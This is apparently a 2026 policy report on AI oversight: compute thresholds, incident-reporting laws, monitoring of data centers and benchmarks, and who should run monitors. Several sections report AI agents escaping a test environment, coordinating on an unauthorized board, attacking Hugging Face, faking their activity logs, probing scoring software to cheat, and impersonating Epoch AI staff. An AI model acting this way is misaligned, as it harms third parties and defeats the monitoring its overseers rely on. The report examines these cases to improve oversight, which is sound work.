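Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before anyone can test the model, so regulators can use that estimate to decide who must run tests. Other criteria can then narrow or widen the group. The revenue test spares small companies some of the paperwork, and the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

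This reply seems right for reporting laws, where a filter that catches too many models mostly creates extra paperwork. Barnett is criticizing an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above a threshold, and he accepts that close monitoring of training may matter less where a government relies on companies' own reports. The revenue test is harder to defend, because a well-funded startup with no product could train a frontier model without owing the state a safety framework or quarterly summaries. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, which gives the state a regular chance to fix such gaps.

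All these thresholds depend on developers counting their own compute honestly. Outside estimates can expose a large understatement, but they are too rough to settle a borderline case such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The incidents below all involved AI agents that reached systems outside their developers' control:

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
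|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organizations | From April | July 30, from Anthropic | Over three months for the earliest test involved |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website | May | September, from Reuters | About four months |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10, when the Australian government was told | 84 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, from Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days |

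The delay was shortest when the victim reported the attack first. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it the next day. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

Four cases are too few to average, and they are not a random sample. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Undisclosed incidents may well have longer delays than these four.

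The table also can't show whether a developer would have missed a legal deadline, because the deadlines run from discovery rather than from the event. If the state laws had applied to the Hugging Face attack, a discovery on July 20 would have given OpenAI until July 23 to report in New York and until August 4 in California. Its public announcement came before both dates. Counting from discovery gives more time to developers that monitor their agents badly. New York limits this problem somewhat by starting the clock when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

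### Why the largest incident was not reportable

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
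- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack could meet parts of this definition but doubted it met all of them. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't apply. It was harder to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to show,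 because the incident injured no one and did limited financial damage.

California's emergency office took the same view. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

On August 26, 16 days after Snow spoke, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is fairly strong evidence of deception against a developer's monitoring. A regulator could still reasonably decide that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. But a developer has to make that judgment before anyone else has the facts, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

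The office defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument is weak because a report takes little work. It needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that such short reports should cover more events, including any that reveal unexpected capabilities or failed safeguards, and that agencies should have the power to investigate when they need details. They also warn that if reporting is tied to risk assessments with no minimum standard, a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

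*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable to SB 53, calling it a critical first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. It too concludes that California has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard the law failed its first big test, because the public evidence about the Hugging Face incident came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to admit.

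OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this description well. The quoted wording doesn't mention reporting such conduct to the state.

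### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI announced in July that agents built on two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had no permission to use. About 700 of them joined the attack.

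According to early accounts, the agents were stealing the test answers, but METR found during the investigation that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring software worked. Both are forms of cheating, but a developer that only locked away the answers would not address the second.

METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how well the company had investigated and fixed them. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish when OpenAI should have known.

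### Checking reports from inside

If a developer files no report, the government can't tell whether nothing happened or the developer kept quiet, but employees often can. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and it lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must also tell employees about these rights and set up an internal channel for raising concerns.

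The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to see an agent's faked logs might not qualify. An employee who reported something like the Hugging Face attack might also have to argue that it posed a catastrophic risk, the same requirement that kept the attack outside the reporting rules. The Assembly text of New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there have only the state's general employment law.

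Published documents give outsiders a weaker check on developers. In February 2026 a watchdog group compared OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's own framework and claimed that the release had violated SB 53. OpenAI disputed this, saying the passage in question was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework (Nolan, 2026). The duty to publish gave the group more to compare, but vague wording in a framework can make a violation very hard to prove.

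Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could compare each company's internal logs with what it tells the government. The Hugging Face investigation shows that the most important terms are which logs evaluators can see, what they can ask and whether they can report what they find. An evaluator limited to 18 days of logs can't find an incident from the month before, and one who isn't allowed to ask when staff first noticed a problem can't check whether the company met a deadline that runs from discovery. Evaluators also need to be free to publish, or at least to tell a regulator, even if the company objects.

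A California court may now examine some of what METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If the case proceeds, the state can ask for internal records that show when employees first saw those signs.

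## How is scattered evidence turned into one estimate?

A monitor has to work with evidence that is incomplete, supplied by people with something to gain, or copied from another source, because it can't wait for a court to make a developer hand over its records. At Colossus 2, for example, outsiders could compare Elon Musk's January 2026 claim of a gigawatt cluster with satellite images and, months later, with SpaceX's stock market filing.

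### Counting sources

Komersant's news article *Musk's company is the first in the world*, published the day after Musk's post, attributes the gigawatt claim to him in the text but presents it as fact in the headline. The post and the article count as one source for the claim, as do two articles that quote the same leak.

Copying is harder to notice in databases. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists Epoch AI's data as the baseline for a public data center tracker. GDELT Cloud's *AI Compute (Epoch AI)* describes how the company loads the same data into its news database, and Globaia links its site records to Epoch AI's pages. If all three agree with Epoch AI about a site's power, their agreement is not further evidence that the figure is right.

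Circular reasoning can also happen within one institute. Epoch AI estimates how many chips SpaceXAI owns from its own analysis of SpaceXAI's data centers, so the ownership figure isn't independent evidence for the data center figures. To avoid this circularity, its analysts use only the independent parts of the ownership data when they infer which chips a site holds.

A practical test of whether two sources are independent is whether a single mistake could make both wrong. A satellite image and a SpaceX prospectus pass this test, because a misleading sentence in the prospectus would not change the number of chillers beside the building.

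### Grading sources and claims

Military intelligence services record how far they trust a report using a standard system, often called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. A number rates the claim, from 1 (confirmed independently) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for a claim nobody can judge. The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false claim.

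SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, shows why even one document needs more than one grade. SpaceX says it has brought online two clusters at Colossus 2, of about 110,000 processors each. It says it expects the next phase to add at least 220,000 more, and it warns investors not to place undue reliance on statements about the future. These grades are illustrative:

| Evidence about Colossus 2 | Motive or limitation | Grade |
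|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim of a gigawatt in January | Promotes his company | D5 |
| Two clusters that SpaceX says are online | Investors can sue over false statements | B2 |
| The expansion that SpaceX expects | A forecast that favors the company | B3 |
| Satellite images of cooling equipment | Show capacity, not use | A2 |

A database should also rate the certainty of each field rather than of each site. On October 30, Epoch AI named Meta as the owner and user of QTS Cedar Rapids but marked both as speculative, although the evidence for the building itself is much stronger. Epoch AI's older table of clusters had a column for certainty and another for possible duplicates, which is useful when two press reports might describe the same machine under different names.

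### Physical limits and competing explanations

An analyst can reject some claims without knowing anything about their source. For example, 3DTested reported roughly 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in January, which could not have kept a gigawatt of chips from overheating.

That doesn't settle what Musk meant. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), former CIA analyst Richards Heuer recommended listing every reasonable explanation and looking for evidence that conflicts with each one. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help choose between them. Musk could have meant that Colossus 2 was running a gigawatt, that the two Colossus sites together had reached one, or that Colossus 2 would reach one later. Allowing for some exaggeration, his post fits all three. The cooling rules out a gigawatt at Colossus 2 alone. The two sites had roughly 580 MW of IT power, or about 810 MW with a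 peak PUE of 1.4, so the combined reading is a stretch but not absurd. SpaceX's later filing gave about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for both sites together. The evidence best fits the third reading, that Musk meant a gigawatt planned for Colossus 2.

In a 2019 experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel found mixed evidence that Heuer's method reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent. The method is probably more useful as a reminder to consider other explanations than as a way to calculate an answer.

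Physical checks can also be less decisive than they look. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. SpaceX's figures for the existing clusters and the expansion add up to at least 830 MW of server power, and adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment gives 946. Epoch AI also calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900, which gave it confidence that the expansion had happened. These figures are 10% and 5% below 946, so either the cooling and turbine estimates are slightly low or some of the chips weren't running yet. The gaps are too small to reject the 946 MW estimate.

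### The largest run Colossus 2 could perform

By the end of November, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had reached 1.475 million H100e. Suppose SpaceXAI used the whole site for one training run, at 30% utilization for 100 days:

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.30 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about fifteen times the estimate for Grok 4. The August figure of 1.112 million H100e would have given 5.7 × 10²⁷, so an estimate like this should state its date.

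The assumed 30% of peak 8-bit speed is generous. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training reached only about 17%, which would give 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP here. The higher figure is reasonable for estimating the largest possible run but would be wrong for a typical one.

The next step is to put a range on the result. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and the same factor can serve for H100e. Suppose utilization and duration are each within a factor of 1.5, which means 20–45% and 67–150 days. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.15, but that would require all three errors to be large and in the same direction. If they are independent, some will partly cancel. Because the quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and the analyst can combine the errors as the square root of the sum of their squares:

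√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)²) = √(0.113 + 0.164 + 0.164) ≈ 0.665

e^0.665 ≈ 1.9

The range is therefore about 4 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If each factor covers 80% of cases, the combined factor also covers roughly 80%.

An exact chip count would reduce the overall factor only from 1.9 to 1.8. A monitor that wants a better estimate should therefore focus on utilization and duration, which satellite images don't show.

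The assumption that errors are independent can fail. SpaceXAI might extend a training run because its chips were slower than expected. The errors in duration and utilization would then offset each other, and the true range would be narrower. An error in the H100 conversion would affect every site, so comparing sites wouldn't reveal it.

For calculations that add as well as multiply, an analyst can use the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer draws random values for every input thousands of times and the analyst looks at the spread of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the distribution for each input, the reasoning behind it, and a median and 90% interval at every step, so readers who disagree with an assumption can see where it enters the calculation.

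### Capacity is not use

These estimates describe what Colossus 2 could do. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. If half the site serves customers, the largest possible run falls to 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven to eight times the training compute of Grok 4. If the share available for training is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the overall uncertainty grows to a factor of 2.2, and the range becomes 1.7 × 10²⁷ to 8.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

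The known leases suggest how realistic that case is. measuredai says in *xAI's Colossus Cluster* that Anthropic's share of the Colossus sites is roughly 325,000 GPUs. robonomics assumes in *SpaceX* that Anthropic has all 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and infers that it rents another 95,000 at Colossus 2. Those two figures also total 325,000, but the match isn't independent confirmation because both newsletters are describing the same contract.

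At about 2.53 H100e each, the 95,000 GPUs make up 16% of Colossus 2. Google has a separate deal for 110,000 GPUs, according to robonomics. If those are also at Colossus 2 and of the same generation, the two leases would take up 35% of the site. For half the site to serve customers, SpaceXAI would have to use another 15% for its own products and Cursor. That seems plausible, but Anthropic could also use some of the chips it rents to train models instead of serving customers.

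Data centers typically draw only 60–80% of their power capacity. Some of that gap comes from idle time, which the 30% utilization may already include, so a further deduction for the gap could count the same loss twice.

### Updating on new evidence

Knowing what a site could do, a monitor may want the probability that a developer is training there now. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the probability starts at 30%, and a technician at the site then tells a reporter that a large run has begun. The monitor judges that it would hear this 80% of the time if training were under way and 20% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because the technician had confused training with inference. Bayes' rule gives:

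Odds = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.71

Probability = 1.71 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 63%

The monitor can repeat this for each later piece of evidence:

| New evidence | Chance if training | Chance if not | Ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician's account | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| A second outlet quotes the same technician | – | – | 1 | 63% |
| Power draw stays flat day and night for three weeks | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 75% |
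| A filing shows that another company rents most of the site | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 43% |

If the monitor had mistaken the second article for an independent report of equal quality, the probability would have risen to 87% at that point.

People often mistake a source's reliability for the probability that its claim is true. If the starting probability had been 5%, evidence from the same technician would have raised it only to 17%. The monitor needs to know how often a source gives false alarms as well as how often it is right about real events. A monitor that keeps records could eventually measure the ratio for each source grade. Until then the ratios are judgments, and the monitor should publish them so that readers can try their own.

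### Linking many records

An informal proposal called "AML for AI" would adapt banks' anti-money-laundering systems, which connect accounts, owners and payments that look harmless individually, to open records on AI infrastructure. It would link company registers, customs data, building permits, grid connection requests, water use, job postings and satellite images to find combinations that suggest a hidden data center or preparations for a large training run.

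Suppose an unknown company applies for generator permits, a firm at the same address asks for a large grid connection, and a recruiter in the same county advertises for GPU technicians. Suppose also that each record is three times as likely to appear if there is an unlisted AI data center as if there isn't. If the probability of such a data center was 1% at the start, three independent records raise it to 21%. That is high enough to justify buying a satellite image, but too low to justify publishing an accusation.

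Parts of such a system exist. Ungovr's tracker links every record to its source and uses US Environmental Protection Agency facility identifiers, which connect a site to its compliance history. GDELT Cloud gives each organization a single identifier, so news reports and chip data about that organization appear together.

Matching names is tedious, and mistakes can create false connections, because thousands of unrelated companies can share one registration agent's address. SpaceXAI appears in older records as xAI, and SpaceX uses "COLOSSUS II" for data centers in both Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. A program that treated the two towns as separate sites could count the same chips twice.

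Banks also have an advantage over an outside monitor because the law makes them identify their customers, whereas a monitor may find only a shell company.

### AI tools for permits and filings

Nobody can read every county's permits, so analysts use AI tools for some of the searching. Epoch AI uses them to find permit databases, search the documents and look for company statements, though its staff still do some of the work by hand.

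These tools can make plausible mistakes. They can take planned capacity for installed capacity, facility power for IT power, or a two-GPU package for a single GPU. They can also return five articles that repeat one press release, or cite a document that doesn't contain the number. An analyst should open the original document and save a copy before entering any figure in the database.

There seem to be no published error rates for AI searches of permits and filings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the nearest evidence, a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on the institute's capability index.

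Even an accurate tool produces many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose it screens 100,000 permits, of which 100 are for AI data centers, and it catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 real cases and 999 false ones. Checking those 1,089 permits by hand is much less work than checking all 100,000, but the tool would still miss 10 sites. These would be almost impossible to find by sampling the rejected permits, because a random 1,000 would probably include none of them. A better way to test how many sites the tool misses is to mix in permits for known sites and count how many it flags.

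Monitors may also have to deal with other people's AI agents. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but didn't reach any private data. An agent that can impersonate staff can also send a convincing false tip, so an anonymous tip should start with a grade of F6 however well written it is.

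### Checking old estimates

SpaceX's filing let outsiders check the claims in the January dispute. It lists 210 MW for the first cluster, which is about a fifth of what Musk had claimed for the site and well within the estimated cooling capacity. Epoch AI now lists 239 MW for January, but that figure should not count as another success because the institute derived it from the filing.

In other cases, Epoch AI has been wrong. In April 2026 it cut its estimate of the planned capacity of Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert explained that five buildings it had included were not the ones Meta had fitted with 129,000 H100s. The expert also said that a tent on the site was not for AI. The analysts had misjudged what the buildings were for, and better images might not have prevented the mistake.

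How a monitor publishes corrections also matters. Epoch AI's log separates construction progress from revisions. It listed growth at Huawei's Wuhu site as progress on November 1 and, five days later, listed the cut caused by the new chip mix as a revision. Without the labels, a reader might think Huawei had removed almost half its computing power within a week. The labels aren't perfect, though, since an increase at Stargate Abilene on November 1 is labeled as progress but came from a projected opening date rather than an observation.

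Companies can also remove disclosures from their filings. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, but the later version omitted this figure. Epoch AI assumes construction costs $12 million per megawatt at every site. If the draft figure covers the same costs, Epoch AI's August estimate of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 was almost $9 billion too high. A monitor should therefore save every version of a filing.

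Epoch AI's forecasts were too early for five sites, which suggests that its method underestimates delays. Four of these are the late sites described earlier. The fifth is Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, which Epoch AI expected to reach about a gigawatt of facility power in March 2026, but which still had only about 0.76 GW at the end of November. The completion date for Microsoft's Wisconsin site has also slipped, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

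Those forecasts gave months without probabilities, so nobody can score them formally. If they had included probabilities, a monitor could have used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Since all five dates were wrong, someone who gave each a 70% chance would have scored 0.49, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

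A forecaster can make any record look good by choosing which forecasts to mention. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying it used its data to predict Oracle's deals many months before the announcement. That may well be true, but outsiders can't see how many of SemiAnalysis's other predictions failed.

Ranges should also be tested against later disclosures. If 80% ranges are well calibrated, about eight of ten disclosed values should fall inside their ranges. The chance of five or fewer doing so is only about 3%, so ten independent disclosures are enough to reveal badly overconfident ranges, but not slightly overconfident ones.

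## Who should run a monitor, and what should it publish?

An estimate helps only people who can see it and have reason to trust it. Nonprofits, companies, governments and international bodies all track frontier AI. They differ in what they can find out, who funds them and how much they publish.

### The bodies that do this work now

Epoch AI (2026) reports that it spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff. The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology department, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The center recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

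| Body | Access | Legal powers | Money | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Public material, mostly released models | None | $5 million spent in 2025, from donors and clients | Everyone, apart from some private work for clients |
| SemiAnalysis | Satellite images and industry data | None | Sales to companies | Paying customers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release | None, so it relies on cooperation | £66 million a year | Government, and the public in part |
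| CAISSI | Models before release | None, so it relies on cooperation | $10 million a year | Government |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models | Can demand both, and fine developers | European Commission | Mostly the Commission |
| Intelligence services | Secret collection | Set by national law | Governments, mostly in secret | A few officials |
| OECD, International AI Safety Report, UN panel | Mostly published research and government data | None | Governments | Everyone |

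The best access often comes with limits on publication. METR got deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol by letting OpenAI approve its report. Epoch AI considered testing unreleased models in 2025 but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned (*What is Epoch?*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies, so the public can't check it.

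The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For example, someone testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know which of the model's answers are correct.

But a government has its own interests. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included a new biosecurity laboratory, which will get up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but the government runs both, so it now benefits from two developers whose models the institute tests.

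The American center's problems are more serious. In April 2026 the government fired its director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress started asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that three senior officials will move there. Critics fear the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

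A House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would protect the center's independence better if it also gave the director a fixed term and required the center to publish its results.

Intelligence services can collect information without a developer's consent, but outsiders rarely see their findings. In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. That may bring more intelligence work into AI policy, though the public would probably learn little from it.

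### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. That is about 96% of the donations with a stated amount. The latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Losing this donor would threaten Epoch's work, which supplies most of the public map of data centers.

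Epoch also works for paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the EU AI Office. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it doesn't lobby. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a small financial interest in the industry it measures.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had commissioned it. On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support.

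The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems not to discuss them even by email, for security, but had not actively told them about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

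Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI owns all 300 problems it commissioned. It has the solutions to 250 of them and receives only the questions for the other 50, which are the holdout set. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch told only some of them.

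Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Critics asked for a written agreement, but also pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems, by running many small experimental models on them and keeping the designs that score best. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do that with FrontierMath. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

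The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch was still building it when o3's score came out. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score but couldn't vouch for it yet. Even a finished set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage, because a model whose true score is 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on it by chance. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, though it would have little reason to risk being caught.

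Epoch has since promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access, tell every contributor who is paying, and name each benchmark's funders when it is released. These promises came too late for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Epoch held back 20 of that tier's 50 problems, a larger share than before but too few for a precise check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

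OpenAI is still a client of Epoch, whose funding page lists it for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, presumably connected to the corrections that Epoch published that June. An audit that focused on the problems OpenAI's models had failed would raise OpenAI's scores more than its competitors', even if every correction was right. When a sponsor's own models are being scored, a monitor needs to explain how it chose which problems to check.

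The funding page doesn't list how much clients pay, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on OpenAI. A commenter on the original post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Epoch raised about $7.4 million in 2024, so a payment of that size could have been 5% to 27% of a year's income.

### Proposals for a global observatory

The usual model for an international monitor is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a similar panel to assess the evidence on AI safety. Two of its seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI developers at the time. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman wanted such a body to collect data on which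 models exist, their capabilities and their technical specifications. That data would fill gaps in the public record, but a scientific panel can't force developers to disclose details such as parameter counts.

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, in *The world needs a global AI observatory*, proposed a body with four tasks:

- keep a global database of AI incidents in a standard format
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
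- gather evidence on how AI affects areas such as jobs, education and health care
- publish a yearly report with forecasts for the next two to three years

It would also have a channel for whistleblowers, and it would leave policy to governments. The incident database would probably add the most to existing work, because state laws didn't require even the Hugging Face attack to be reported. The register could miss a powerful model that only its developer uses, because it would select systems partly by how many people they affect and for how many hours. None of the four tasks covers chips or data centers.

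A longer version, *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, presents the observatory as necessary for more serious regulation later. Apollo Research (2025), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, wants a UN observatory to focus instead on the science of evaluations. This could help with problems that no single tester can settle, such as how to score a model that cheats.

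Some international bodies already study AI. Mulgan and colleagues say the OECD's AI observatory focuses on national policies and trends. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on AI's risks. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in April 2026, according to Aesop Academy (2026). The panel is loosely modeled on the IPCC and covers subjects from health care to democratic institutions, so frontier development will be only part of its work.

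The main weakness of the IPCC model is that it is slow. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* notes that the IPCC began in 1988 and took seven years to report a discernible human influence on the climate. At that pace, an AI panel started in late 2019, before GPT-3, would be reaching its first such finding now. Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that relying on peer-reviewed research rules out the most current information, which developers hold privately. Including more countries gives the conclusions more political weight but slows the work.

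Carnegie therefore recommends several complementary bodies, with the UN and its member states producing periodic reports. A small nonprofit can update a site's entry within days, a regulator can demand documents, and a UN panel can get governments to accept a shared account of the evidence. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, because a single observatory would probably do at least one of these jobs badly.

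### The case for open data

Publication lets outsiders correct a monitor's mistakes. An industry expert was able to correct Epoch's estimate for Meta's Prometheus because Epoch had said which buildings it was counting. Publication also helps people who can't afford private research, such as residents checking a site's turbines against its permit. According to Epoch's report on its work in 2025, a German think tank relied on Epoch's list of clusters to compare Germany's computing power with that of other countries.

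Withholding the data would do little to keep it from the industry. Developers can order satellite images of a competitor's site or buy from SemiAnalysis. The public and smaller governments would lose the most.

### Site security and exposed sources

A map of data centers could help someone who wants to attack one. Publishing locations alone adds little risk, because Google already publishes its own and commercial directories list many others. But Epoch's annotated images also outline the main power equipment at Abilene and the backup generators at an Amazon site in Mississippi, which a saboteur might find more useful than an address.

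Delaying publication wouldn't help much, since a substation stays in place for decades. A monitor could instead publish each site's totals and show the annotated images only to vetted researchers, but then fewer people could catch errors like the misidentified cooling units at Fairwater. The equipment at most sites is already visible in ordinary satellite images, so the public annotations seem worth keeping. The case for restricting them is stronger for military sites or during a war.

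Sources need a different kind of protection. In its older list of clusters, Epoch AI removed the names and links from Chinese entries and rounded their values to one significant figure. It keeps the full data private "to protect the data sources". Epoch doesn't describe the danger, but if a foreign database linked to a web page, officials could presumably take the page down or punish whoever wrote it.

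Removing the links protects sources fairly well. Rounding the chip counts adds less protection. A listed value of 20,000 chips can mean anything from 15,000 to 25,000, but a reader who already knows of a very large cluster could still recognize it, because few others are that size. Rounding errors mostly cancel across many clusters, so readers could still use the list to estimate a national total. But they can't check the evidence, notice a cluster listed twice, or correct a wrong entry.

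Epoch's newer database names Chinese sites such as Horinger and shows satellite images of them. Nobody in China can take those images down. This suggests that hiding only the evidence that could expose someone, and publishing the rest, is a better rule than treating a whole country differently.

### Could estimates speed up a race?

Making entries anonymous would not address the fear that estimates of a rival's strength will make governments and developers build faster, because rivals would still see the national totals, which are what they want to know. People in the United States could cite a high estimate of China's computing power to argue for more spending, and people in China could cite a low one to argue for the same.

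But secrecy makes rumors harder to disprove. Without public estimates of chip production, American officials and companies might have believed the reports of Z.ai's gigawatt data center. It is hard to say whether accurate estimates slow a race more often than they speed it up, but exaggerated ones seem more dangerous, and open data makes those easier to correct.

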